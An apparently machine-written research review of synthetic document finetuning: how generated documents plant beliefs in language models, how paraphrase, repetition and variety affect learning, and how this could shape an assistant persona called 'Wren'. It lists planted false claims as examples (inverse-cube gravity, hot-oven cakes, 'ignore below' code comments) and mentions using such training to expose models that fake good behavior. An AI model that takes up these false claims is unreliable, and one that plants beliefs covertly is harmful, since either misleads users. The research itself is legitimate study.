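| Debate | Defend the claim for four turns against Claude 4 Sonnet |

A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation from a few plausible numbers. Slocum and colleagues chose the maintenance budget because it depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. The first three tests measure what the researchers call generality, and the last three measure robustness.

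The researchers compared SDF with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, they kept the claim in the system prompt, using the best of 20 versions that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. Mechanistic editing, which finds the weights most responsible for a fact and overwrites them, did badly throughout. A good system prompt worked about as well as SDF on the generality tests, but the prompted model often gave up the claim when challenged, while the SDF model mostly kept it. Telling the SDF model that it had just learned something false lowered its scores only slightly, and in debates it often defended the claim with details from the universe context.

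These results were weaker for the least plausible claims, including some that models seemed to have learned. A model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to find the error in a text about the law, the model identified the law as false.

Longer reasoning did not help models recover the truth. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350 °F is the common advice, but it still answered 450 °F. Within a single chain of reasoning, models switched between the planted claim and the truth at most 10% of the time.

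Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that it found ambiguous. A maintenance estimate that mentions no temperature would usually count as ambiguous. The scores therefore show which version the tested model uses when it uses either, but are less informative about how often the claim comes up.

### Forty thousand paraphrases against forty thousand documents

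To find out what variety contributes, Slocum and colleagues kept the training set at 40,000 documents and changed the number of distinct prompts that a model used to write them. With 400 prompts, for example, each would have to produce 100 documents. At the lowest setting, a single prompt produced 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context instead of documents.

On direct questions about the claim, the number of prompts made little difference, and paraphrases did about as well as documents. But scores on tests of whether the model had worked the claim into the rest of its knowledge rose greatly as the prompts became more varied. The researchers conclude that diversity is a key reason SDF generalizes as far as it does.

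O'Neill found the same gap between stating a fact and using it, but with far less text. This is also a harder test of paraphrasing than a few hundred rewordings of one sentence, because a universe context already includes reasons and consequences, and the paraphrases must have restated many of those consequences thousands of times. The model still made less use of the claim in other settings. A likely reason is that every paraphrase presents the claim as information about cakes, whereas a recipe or an inspection report shows the claim affecting something.

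The lowest setting differs from the others in the type of text as well as the number of texts, because it uses paraphrases of the context instead of documents with an author and a purpose. A separate experiment suggests that the type of text matters. The researchers generated plain expository text that stated the claim directly, with no fictional document around it, and it did worse than documents with the same total number of tokens.

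### How much text, and how many passes

Slocum and colleagues also trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. At 10,000, the more plausible claims already scored high on direct questions. Scores kept rising up to 40,000 documents for the least plausible claims and on the hardest direct test, in which the model reads both the true and the false universe context and decides which is more likely. By comparison, the 300 rewordings of each chatbot's description in 2023 came to only a few thousand tokens.

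*Propensities Please* (2026), which uses SDF to expose models that fake good behavior, gives a similar figure. Models recalled the facts well after about one million tokens for a universe with one or two key facts, and the final training sets had two million to be safe. Training settings mattered little as long as the number of tokens per fact and the total change in the weights stayed the same.

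These experiments change the amount of text and the amount of training together. To separate them, Slocum and colleagues fixed the number of training steps and varied how many of the documents were unique, from 40,000 documents seen once to 2,000 seen 20 times each. Generating only 2,000 documents would cut the cost from $80 to about $4. The repetition did little or no harm for the more plausible claims, but it weakened belief in the least plausible ones. For example, belief (measured with open questions) that programmers widely use the comment "ignore below" to make code reviewers skip a section fell from 80% to 50%.

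In the earlier experiment, 2,000 documents seen once were barely enough for belief to begin to appear. When the model saw them 20 times, they produced almost as much belief in a plausible claim as 40,000 different documents. Repetition had not helped with the invented chatbots, where the model saw copies of one sentence, but these 2,000 documents were already varied. Repetition could also make up for a smaller update. With the smallest possible LoRA matrices, belief was much weaker than with larger ones after one pass through the 40,000 documents, but it was strong after ten.

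Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, found that several passes over a smaller set of documents can work better than one pass over a larger set. Its researchers trained OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b with a fixed budget of about 20.5 million tokens. That allowed a single pass over about 9,600 documents of some 2,100 tokens each, four times as long as those of Slocum and colleagues. They also tried the same budget with three, five and seven passes over fewer documents. In several experiments, three passes over about 3,200 documents gave the best recall and the largest change in behavior.

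They published no scores for this comparison, and they referred only to "several" experiments, not all of them. Their aim also differed, since they wanted the model to use the planted information in its decisions during a test. Often it did not, even when it could state the information if asked. One remedy was to write documents closer to the situation in which the model would need the claim. For example, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect when the model rewrites a TypeScript program. A document on what the regulators require of TypeScript services gives the model a more direct link.

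More variety is therefore not always better. The number of generation prompts determines how many situations and genres the planted claim appears in, and reducing it made the model worse at using the claim. The number of unique texts, however, can fall a long way while the remaining texts still cover most of those situations, and another pass over them may then help as much as new texts, or more. Forty thousand paraphrases are also 40,000 unique texts, but they gave the worst results for indirect use.

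Sutradhar and Roger report a related pattern in a single model they trained to believe whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt, then tested on facts it had never seen. With 40 training facts, the share of answers that followed the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 21% with one document per fact to 28% with 100 documents and 32% with 500. They concluded that more than about 100 documents per fact did not help. Adding different facts did help, raising belief on simple questions from 65% with 100 facts to 86% with 10,000. The model had to learn to believe any tagged fact, so the number of different facts mattered more than the number of documents about each one.

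### What the documents should be like

Slocum and colleagues also tested which qualities of a document matter. They began with a poor set of documents that contradicted the universe context, touched on the claim only vaguely and contained leftover text such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised the set in different ways, each focused on one quality. Making the documents consistent with the context substantially increased belief in the claim, as did stating the claim more clearly and directly. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

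Wang and colleagues also learned by accident that consistency matters. They first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief. Two months later they found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context. The drafts sometimes contradicted that context, and revision had been fixing the contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision increased belief, while a second left it the same or slightly lower.

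The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none, and the models believed the claim equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. GPT-3 did learn to treat the invented outlet TechNews as reliable, but from evidence in its training data, whereas a famous name was the only sign of reliability in these documents.

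The researchers warned the models that the documents were false by putting a notice at the top of each one, beginning "This is a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data". This lowered belief only in the least plausible claims. The models could recognize the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but they evidently still learned the content.

When the researchers trained the model on conversations whose system prompt gave the false facts and told it to pretend they were true, the model did not believe the claims once that prompt was removed. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. This is a reason to present a trait as something the assistant does, rather than as a role it has been told to play.

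### Plausible and implausible claims

How well SDF works depends heavily on what the model would have expected beforehand. The researchers sorted their 24 claims into four classes.

| Class | Example of a planted claim |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |
| Event before it ends | Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
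| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

The cake claim is in the last class. A claim's class is only a rough guide to whether planting it will succeed. The untrained model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success only weakly. A better predictor was the probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question, which accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

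Plausibility also affects how the network represents a claim. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. One possible cue is that the generated documents use words such as "surprising" far more often than web text does. The researchers recommend not describing a planted fact as unexpected in the documents, which would also be sensible for a profile of Wren.

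### Is a trait plausible?

None of the 24 claims is about how an assistant behaves or what it values, and Slocum and colleagues list normative beliefs among the things they have not tested. Applying the results to an assistant's character therefore relies on analogy.

The claim "Wren admits its own mistakes" resembles a claim about an event after the training data ends. The model knows nothing about Wren that contradicts it, and assistants that admit mistakes are not unusual. If the analogy holds, a few million tokens might be enough, with several passes over a few thousand documents that show Wren in many situations.

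Other traits go against what a model already does. Suppose earlier training has made a model inclined to agree with users, and the documents say that Wren disagrees with a user who is wrong. This is easy to believe as a fact about Wren, but replying that way conflicts with the model's habit, so the trait may behave more like the cake claim or the law of gravity. The model could then describe Wren correctly and still agree with the user, much as the gravity model used the inverse-cube law in one setting and rejected it in another.

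A developer could check this before writing any documents by adapting the best predictor that Slocum and colleagues found. For each of a set of test conversations, the developer would compare how probable the untrained model makes a reply that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The same trait may be plausible in one conversation and implausible in another; for example, a model might readily correct a wrong distance but be unlikely to correct an answer that the user has just praised. If traits behave like facts in this respect, the conversations where the trait starts out least likely need the most new documents, while repetition may be enough for the rest.

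## Paraphrases against new explanations at an equal token budget

Forty thousand paraphrases taught the cake claim less thoroughly than forty thousand varied documents, but the claim was false and the two sets differed in several ways. Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training models on either paraphrases or new explanations of real documents, with the same number of tokens about the documents for every model. They used the base versions of OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights.

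The material consisted of 36 documents: twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions from US federal appeals courts and twelve medical case reports. All appeared after OLMo-2's pretraining data cutoff. The researchers also searched the pretraining data for each document's title and ten of its sentences, and found no matches.

### Four ways to spend the same tokens

GPT-4.1 paraphrased the documents paragraph by paragraph, keeping headings and technical terms. GPT-5-mini wrote the auxiliary views, which were textbook chapters for students, answered forum questions from a confused reader, and blog posts. The researchers then trained the models under four conditions.

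| Condition | Text about the documents |
|---|---|
| Source | The originals, repeated |
| Paraphrases | The originals and nine paraphrases of each, in rotation |
| Paraphrases plus auxiliary views | The same rotation, with chapters, forum answers and blog posts in every batch |
| Auxiliary views only | Chapters, forum answers and blog posts, without the originals |

Adding auxiliary views also adds text about the subject, and that alone could improve the scores. The researchers therefore repeated parts of the originals or paraphrases in the other conditions until the token totals matched. Over 100 training steps, each condition included about 41 million tokens of text related to the documents, enough to show every original nearly 200 times. General web text filled the rest of each batch.

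GPT-5.4 wrote the test items, which are statements with their last words missing. A factual probe tests something stated in a single sentence of the document, and an inference probe requires the model to combine statements. For example, one paper says that a quantity called the partition function takes a lot of computation to estimate, and elsewhere that it cancels out after a substitution. In the inference probe, the model must name the hard-to-compute quantity that no longer needs estimating. There were 6,435 factual and 430 inference probes, and GPT-5.4 also turned most of them into multiple-choice questions.

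### The setting closest to pretraining

Most of the runs used batches of 256 sequences and a new learning-rate schedule. To better match real pretraining, Lee and colleagues resumed the 7-billion-weight model from a late checkpoint, with its original data stream, optimizer state and schedule, and a batch of 1,024. They added the documents for 100 steps. The table gives the log-probability of the correct ending, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

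| Condition | Factual questions correct | Inference questions correct | Factual log-probability | Inference log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 | −14.79 |
| Source | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 | −12.85 |
| Paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 | −12.53 |
| Paraphrases plus auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 | −10.82 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 | −10.62 |

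Repeating or paraphrasing the documents barely changed the score on inference questions. The gain from 41.3% to 42.1% is about three of the 322 questions, while training on auxiliary views alone gained about 31. Auxiliary views alone also did best on factual questions, although the model never saw the original documents.

On factual log-probability, however, auxiliary views alone scored about two lower than the source, which makes the correct words roughly seven times less likely. This is probably because the factual probes take their answers from the originals' wording. The originals contain 70% of these answers word for word, and the auxiliary views only 33%. A model trained on explanations alone can pick the right answer from a list more often, but is less likely to produce the exact phrase. Paraphrases plus auxiliary views gave the best factual log-probability, so a developer who needs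 exact terms should keep the original text in the mixture.

The advantage of auxiliary views was small or absent at 1 billion weights, appeared at 7 billion and kept growing through 32 billion. The researchers may have underestimated the effect of size because they used one learning rate for all sizes, although OLMo-2's developers had pretrained the two largest models at higher rates. Adding auxiliary views to paraphrases also raised multiple-choice scores in five other models with 7 to 12 billion weights, by 1 to 3 points on facts and up to 6 on inferences. In a trial with human-written explanations from the web, the advantage also grew with model size, but the trial covered only two documents.

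The genre of the training text made little difference. Models with 7 billion weights trained only on textbook chapters, only on forum answers or only on blog posts scored within about a point of each other on multiple-choice questions. Training on a mixture of the three gave slightly better results on log-probability.

### When paraphrases help

Paraphrases added almost nothing in this setting, whereas in the biography experiments five reworded and shuffled versions had raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%. To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained on six of the documents with different batch sizes.

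With 64 sequences per batch, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on the inference probes for about 20 exposures to the unchanged originals, then its scores leveled off and fell sharply. With nine paraphrases in rotation, it improved for about 40 exposures, with no sharp drop afterward.

Larger batches also prevented the collapse. At 256 sequences per batch, the unchanged originals did nearly as well on inference as the paraphrases. The researchers attribute this to larger batches containing more general text, which makes each update less likely to overfit a few documents. If paraphrases and large batches prevent the same failure, a developer who already uses large batches gains little from paraphrasing. On the factual probes, paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion weights when batches were small, but with batches of 256, paraphrases did worse than the originals in the 7- and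 13-billion-weight models. Paraphrasing slightly hurt the 1-billion-weight model.

The batch-size explanation is meant to reconcile the biography results with an experiment in which paraphrases seemed to do harm. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They resumed pretraining an earlier OLMo model and inserted passages into the batch every 100 steps, ten times in all. They repeated forty passages unchanged, used a new paraphrase each time for another forty, and inserted the last forty only once. They then trained the model on ordinary text for 1,500 steps.

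The probability of the correct answers jumped after each exposure and fell again before the next. Unchanged passages produced larger jumps than paraphrased ones, even on reworded probes and on probes that combined several sentences. But the model forgot the unchanged passages faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups were about level.

Chang and colleagues measured forgetting by the share R of the gain in log-probability that remained t steps after the last peak. It fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of t:

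R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂ / t₁)

A larger a means faster forgetting. For a 7-billion-weight model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for the exact sentences after unchanged repetition and 0.21 after paraphrases. On probes that combined sentences, a was 0.20 after unchanged repetition and 0.15 after paraphrases.

Lee and colleagues cite this study as a case in which paraphrasing made factual learning worse. That is true of the jumps but not of the end of the run, and Chang and colleagues give the slower forgetting as a reason to remove duplicates from pretraining data. Each group also used different passages, which may explain some of the difference.

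Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, while Allen-Zhu and Li used 96 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 49,000. According to the batch-size explanation, paraphrases helped the biography models by reducing overfitting, but the OLMo model was not overfitting, so paraphrases could not help it in the same way.

This is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways. Allen-Zhu and Li trained new models on biographies alone, so their batches contained no general text, and the models made hundreds of passes over them. Chang and colleagues gave a pretrained model ten exposures, fewer than the roughly 20 after which Lee and colleagues saw a collapse. When Chang and colleagues cut their own batch to 128 sequences, the model forgot faster overall, and paraphrases no longer slowed the forgetting. The number of exposures therefore probably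 matters as much as the batch size. Nobody has varied both on the same facts over the whole range between the two studies.

### Generators, probes and short runs

Different models wrote the paraphrases and the auxiliary views, so the auxiliary views might have done better because a better model wrote them. To test this, Lee and colleagues had eleven model configurations write the views. After training on these views, the 7-billion-weight model answered between 38.5% and 40.5% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 37.7% after training on paraphrases. The most effective views came from gpt-oss-20b, which had the least knowledge of the subjects.

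Across the eleven configurations, the amount of text a generator produced correlated with the result at 0.68. But quantity cannot explain the whole advantage of the auxiliary views, because they contain only about 1.6 million tokens of distinct text, while the originals and their nine paraphrases contain about 2.2 million.

The probes are a more serious concern because OpenAI models wrote both the probes and the auxiliary views, and might favor the same phrases in each. The researchers counted how often the probes' answers appeared in each kind of text and found them less often in the auxiliary views than in the originals or paraphrases. But counting phrases cannot detect a conclusion stated in other words. For example, the published textbook excerpt explains that the "unknown normalization" that had made the problem hard is irrelevant, which is almost the inference the example probe tests.

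Some of the gain on inference may therefore come from explanations that include the conclusions, as the worked implications did for the invented metal. The gain is still useful to a developer, but it is weaker evidence that the model has learned to draw conclusions itself. This objection applies less to the improvement on factual questions.

The runs were also short. The researchers measured the models during or right after 100 steps in which every batch contained the documents, and did not then train them on ordinary text. In the experiment on Mars and the other invented subjects, the advantage of unchanged passages disappeared within about a thousand steps of ordinary training. The advantage of auxiliary views might also shrink, or grow if the model forgets them more slowly.

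### Larger budgets

Independent experiments with far more text also favor new treatments of the material over paraphrases. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles that answer 3,449 obscure questions. They generated about four billion words for each method. Repeating the articles gave 15.9% correct answers, paraphrases 25.7%, and generated questions with answers 47.9%. In the method they call active reading, a model first proposes ways to study each article, such as drawing a timeline or an analogy, and then writes a text for each. This gave 63.3%, close to the 65.9% that the model scored without this training when it had the articles in its prompt. Adding more paraphrases stopped helping early, probably because there are only so many ways to reword one article.

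Paraphrases came much closer to new explanations in *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *SPA* used seven prompts, for such things as case studies, discussions between two readers and lists of implications, to expand 200 Wikipedia passages about 4,000-fold, to 120 million tokens. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights trained on this text answered 91.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.9% after training on the same amount of paraphrases. At 22 million tokens, the mixture of seven prompts scored 87.7%, and no single prompt scored above 85.5%. Paraphrases may have done so well because the answers in this test are phrases from short passages, and a faithful paraphrase usually keeps those phrases.

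### Repetition and overfitting

If paraphrases help mainly by preventing overfitting, a simpler way of preventing it should work too. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) replaced a random share of the input tokens in every epoch, so the model never saw the same input twice, and trained it to predict the original next word. On descriptions of 24 invented companies, a Mistral model with 7 billion weights began to overfit after about seven epochs of ordinary training, while training on corrupted text stayed stable.

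Training on corrupted versions of the original descriptions gave 26.8% correct answers, compared with 22.4% for ordinary training on nine times as much paraphrased text. Adding paraphrases to the corrupted text raised the score further. Most of the benefit of paraphrasing here seems to come from breaking up the exact sequence of words, as it did when Zhu and colleagues changed only the formatting of biographies.

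The spacing of repeats also matters. Lee and colleagues put the documents in every step, while the Mars passages came 100 steps apart. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), models trained from scratch on web text did much worse when each portion of the text was repeated several times in a row than when the repeats were spread over separate epochs. With spaced repeats, a token in the second epoch was worth 87% to 102% of a new one. Larger models overfitted sooner on a fixed amount of text, so with a billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to about 4 for one with 2 billion. This could explain why paraphrases helped OLMo-2 only from 7 billion weights upward, since the smallest model had less capacity to memorize the originals.

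Repetition can also harm what the model learns from the rest of its data. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) kept exact repeats at 10% of the training tokens and varied how often each repeated document appeared. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, about 1,400 for a model with 34 million weights and 155 for one with 344 million. At that number of repeats, the larger model did no better on new text than a model trained without repeats with two-thirds of the computation.

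*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight updates that a document and its translation would produce. The two updates were more alike in more capable models, so a translation acted more like an exact repeat. If the same holds for paraphrases, their advantage should eventually shrink as models grow. Auxiliary views add examples and reasons as well as new words, which fits the finding that their advantage kept growing in models of up to 32 billion weights.

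### Spending a budget on Wren

A developer who mixes documents about Wren into large batches of general text will probably gain little by rewording the profile. The tokens are better used for explanations, such as a forum answer about why Wren reopened a ticket or a textbook passage on how Wren handles an error the customer has missed. In small batches with little other text, paraphrases or corrupted copies could protect against overfitting. Keeping the original profile in the mixture would help Wren state its rules word for word.

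Some of the text need not mention Wren. Lee and colleagues also tried adding textbook chapters that covered the background to the papers and legal opinions but left out their findings. At an equal token budget, these chapters improved inference about as much as more paraphrases did, but improved factual recall less. For Wren, the equivalent would be a chapter on why people hide mistakes and how this harms their customers. All of these experiments tested knowledge of documents, not behavior.

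## Why model-written restatements resemble one another

OLMo-2 learned more from new explanations than from paraphrases, both written by language models. A developer can generate as many such texts as the budget allows, but each new one tends to add less than the one before. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) studied this with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. They wanted Llama 3 8B, a base model with 8 billion weights, to answer questions about these texts without having them in the prompt.

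### Rewriting books and relating their contents

One method was plain rephrasing. A model rewrote each text again and again from three fixed prompts, which asked for an easy, a medium or a hard version. The researchers' own method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a text and lists its entities, meaning the people, things and ideas that matter in it. For an article about American dentistry, the list included fluoride, enamel and checkups.
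2. GPT-4 receives the text again with two or three entities from the list, and explains what they have to do with each other in that text.

Listing a text's entities allows many different requests, because each pair or triple of entities can be the subject of one. A text with n entities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 20 entities give 190 + 1,140 = 1,330 requests. Rephrasing has only three different requests per text, and repeating them doesn't create new ones.

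Yang and colleagues generated 455 million tokens with EntiGraph, 350 times the length of the original texts. They trained Llama 3 on this text in two passes, along with some ordinary web text, and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The model answered 39.5% correctly before this training, 38.2% after training on the original texts and 56.2% after training on the EntiGraph text. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the texts.

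Each doubling of the number of EntiGraph tokens raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. With rephrasing, accuracy rose more slowly. The gap was clear at 38 million tokens, 29 times as many as in the original texts, and the researchers stopped generating paraphrases there, so it is unknown where that curve would have flattened. Paraphrases of Wikipedia passages did much better in the *SPA* experiment, where the answers were phrases from the passages.

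The gain might have come from GPT-4's own knowledge instead of the variety. To check, the researchers had a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, write 334 million tokens by the same procedure. Accuracy was lower throughout but rose at the same rate.

They explain the growth with a simple model of memorization. Suppose a book connects A with B in one chapter and B with C in another. A language model that only memorizes stated relations will not connect A with C, but a generated text about A and C states that relation outright. After t generated texts, the share of relations that the model knows is approximately

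Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ_k μ(k) · (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share that the book states, and C is the further share that follows from chains of stated relations. The missing pairs fall into groups, where μ(k) is the proportion in group k and a_k is the rate at which new texts fill that group in. The sum shrinks toward zero as t grows, so the curve flattens at p + C once the derivable relations run out. EntiGraph should therefore also saturate, but later. A paraphrase adds nothing in this model because it repeats relations that the book already states. This understates the value of paraphrasing, since rewording helped in several earlier experiments, but it fits the slow growth here.

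### Why the same names come back

In EntiGraph, the variety comes from the list of entities rather than from the generator. When a prompt leaves the details open, a generator tends to return to the same few names, phrases and plots, which is called mode collapse. Apollo Research at one point counted 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in the documents it had generated for synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

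Model-written restatements resemble one another partly because the model writes each one with no record of the others. If it names a scientist Sarah Chen one time in five, about 20,000 of 100,000 documents about a scientist will use that name. Generating another 100,000 doubles the count but leaves the share unchanged.

Training after pretraining also narrows a model's choices. Developers usually adjust the model toward the answers that human raters prefer. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, review research in which raters favored familiar text and this kind of training reduced the range of models' output. The choices a model favors need not be the most common ones in its training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines why current models so often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Of the 78,958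 stories that OLMo 3 saw after pretraining, only about 3,053 (3.8%) contain any of eleven unusual words typical of such tales, but these have an outsized influence on the stories it writes.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. On average, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters. In the French stories, the most common name was Leo, which went to 16.6% of the characters but 0.7% of babies in the French birth records.

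Whole answers also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended questions and found that each model repeated itself and that different models gave strikingly similar answers. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), Davey, Adelöw and colleagues had 23 open models answer 390 prompts in 13 languages, 50 times each. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people.

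Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that *Artificial Hivemind* used answers to unrelated questions as its baseline. Any two answers to the same question have a good deal in common, which accounts for much of the similarity it found, though not all of it. Davey and colleagues avoid this problem because people answered the same prompts as the models. Their largest gap, 0.2, comes from comparing one model with several people, but the fairer comparison, between different models and different people, gives a gap of 0.093. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably makes answers more varied, so a developer can increase variety without retraining the generator.

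### Measuring sameness in ten documents

A count such as 439,000 does not show how varied a collection is, because it grows with the collection. Mozo Quesada and colleagues use the probability that two characters picked at random have the same name, a version of Simpson's index:

S = Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of characters, and c_i is the number with name i. S is 0 if no name repeats and 1 if all the characters have the same name. The effective number of names, 1/S, is roughly how many equally common names would produce the same S.

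The measure works for anything a developer can count. Suppose a developer asks for ten documents in which Wren admits a mistake to a customer, and gets these:

| Feature | Counts in the ten documents | S | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | Ten kinds, once each | 0/90 = 0 | No repeats |
| Customer's name | Sarah Chen 6, Marcus Webb 2, two others once each | 32/90 = 0.36 | 2.8 |
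| Wren's mistake | Wrong departure time 8, wrong refund 2 | 58/90 = 0.64 | 1.6 |

The set is as varied as it can be in kind of document, but it has fewer than three effective names and fewer than two effective mistakes. Giving every customer a new name would bring S for names down to 0 but leave S for mistakes at 0.64. For Wren, the mistakes matter more, because a model trained almost only on mistakes about departure times might not admit other kinds of error. Names could matter too, because the biography models used whatever reliably came before a fact as a cue for it, and a customer called Sarah Chen could become such a cue.

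In the stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected, S for names averaged 0.073, which corresponds to about 14 effective names. Writing more stories from the same prompts would not raise that number.

### Counting a corpus of 164,470 documents

The corpus about the § sign shows how much of a large collection's variety can be nominal. For each of its 33,000 ideas (11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type), Donnelly and colleagues drew the number of documents at random, from 1 to 10. If all ten numbers are equally likely, the average is 5.5, and the expected size is

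11 × 75 × 40 × 5.5 = 181,500 documents

The actual corpus is about 9% smaller. The researchers discarded outputs that contained no usable document, which may account for some of the difference.

Because documents written from one idea tell much the same story, the same measure applies, with ideas in place of names. An idea with c documents adds c(c − 1) to the sum, and this averages 33 when c runs from 1 to 10. So

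S ≈ (33,000 × 33) / 181,500² ≈ 0.000033

and 1/S is about 30,250. The 181,500 documents amount to some 30,000 different stories.

Even this assumes that all 33,000 ideas differ, which is unlikely. The pipeline asks for document types separately for each fact, and the eleven lists of 75 will probably all include common types such as blog posts and academic papers. If the lists were identical, there would be 75 types instead of 825. The ideas can repeat too, because blog posts about different facts draw on the same invented company and its history. If every idea came up three times under different headings, the effective number would fall to about 10,000.

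A developer can estimate the effective number of distinct documents from a sample. A thousand documents contain 499,500 pairs, and if the effective number were 10,000, about 50 of those pairs would tell the same story. Near-repeats can still help, since Apollo Research got good results from several passes over fewer documents. But a near-repeat costs as much to generate as a new document, while a second pass over an existing document requires no generation.

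### Random names and lists of things to avoid

Apollo Research used two methods to keep the name Sarah Chen from recurring. It added a list of names, phrases and patterns to avoid to the prompt, and it put randomly generated names into the prompts. It reported that the random names worked but gave no figures. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured how well lists of things to avoid work in stories.

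| Method | S for names | English names found in official registers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.073 | 52% |
| Ban the model's 20 favorite names | 0.016 | 20% |
| Choose names against a running record | 0.004 | 44% |

A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning specific names moved some of the repetition to new ones. Gemma switched to Hemlock and used it 44 times. Llama 3.3 70B rarely names its characters, but when given a ban list it named 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its S rose from 0.028 to 0.081. The researchers conclude that ban lists displace the problem instead of removing it, but their results are better than that suggests, because S still fell by more than three-quarters on average. The bigger drawback is that the models began to invent names no real person has.

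The full method keeps a running record of the names used so far. The model first writes the story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names and gives a probability for each. A program rejects any set containing a name that makes up 2% or more of the names in the record or of the model's usual output, and takes the most probable set that remains. This uses 3.3 times as many tokens as writing the story directly. Asking for five sets at once, without the record, cut S by 89%, compared with 95% for the full method.

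None of this varies the plot. The same researchers gave every model five pictures to work into each story in a fixed order. They report that without the pictures the stories became more alike, whatever the characters were called (average similarity was 0.312, against 0.271 with the pictures). For Wren, the equivalent of the pictures would be a customer's trade, a kind of error and a reason the customer had not noticed it, all drawn at random by a program. A program also decides what varies in EntiGraph, which uses pairs of entities, and in Sutradhar and Roger's grid of document types, registers and lengths, so the generator only writes the text.

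### Changing the generator or the prompts

If training after pretraining causes much of the sameness, a base model should write more varied text. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 70B three school math problems as examples and had it write new ones. The instruction-tuned version then corrected each draft. In one draft, 45 students travel in buses that hold 23, and the answer is one bus because the other 22 students ride in a school van that the question never mentions. The corrected problem rules out other vehicles, so the answer becomes two buses.

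Problems from the base model had an average similarity of 0.313, compared with 0.421 for problems from the tuned model, and the corrections hardly changed this. The researchers then trained a model with one billion weights on 1,000 problems from each source.

| Source of the training problems | Correct on a school math test |
|---|---|
| No training | 21.8% |
| Tuned model alone | 17.8% |
| Base model alone | 22.4% |
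| People | 26.6% |
| Base drafts, corrected by the tuned model | 29.8% |
| Base drafts, corrected by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

When the tuned model both wrote and corrected the drafts, the score was 25.4%, so correction contributed 7.6 of the 12 points between 17.8% and 29.8%, and the base drafts contributed 4.4. The base model's advantage also disappeared on coding questions, where it copied phrases from its examples and its outputs were more alike than the tuned model's. Base models follow instructions poorly, which would be a bigger problem for documents that all have to agree with one description of Wren.

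Using several generators helps, but only partly. Davey and colleagues found that switching models closed about half of the gap between one model's answers and those of different people. Many models also often use the names Elara, Elias and Leo in their stories. Schaffelder and Gatt (2026), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that finetuning a model on text from several sources can preserve more of the breadth of its output. They studied what the model writes afterward, not how well it learns the content.

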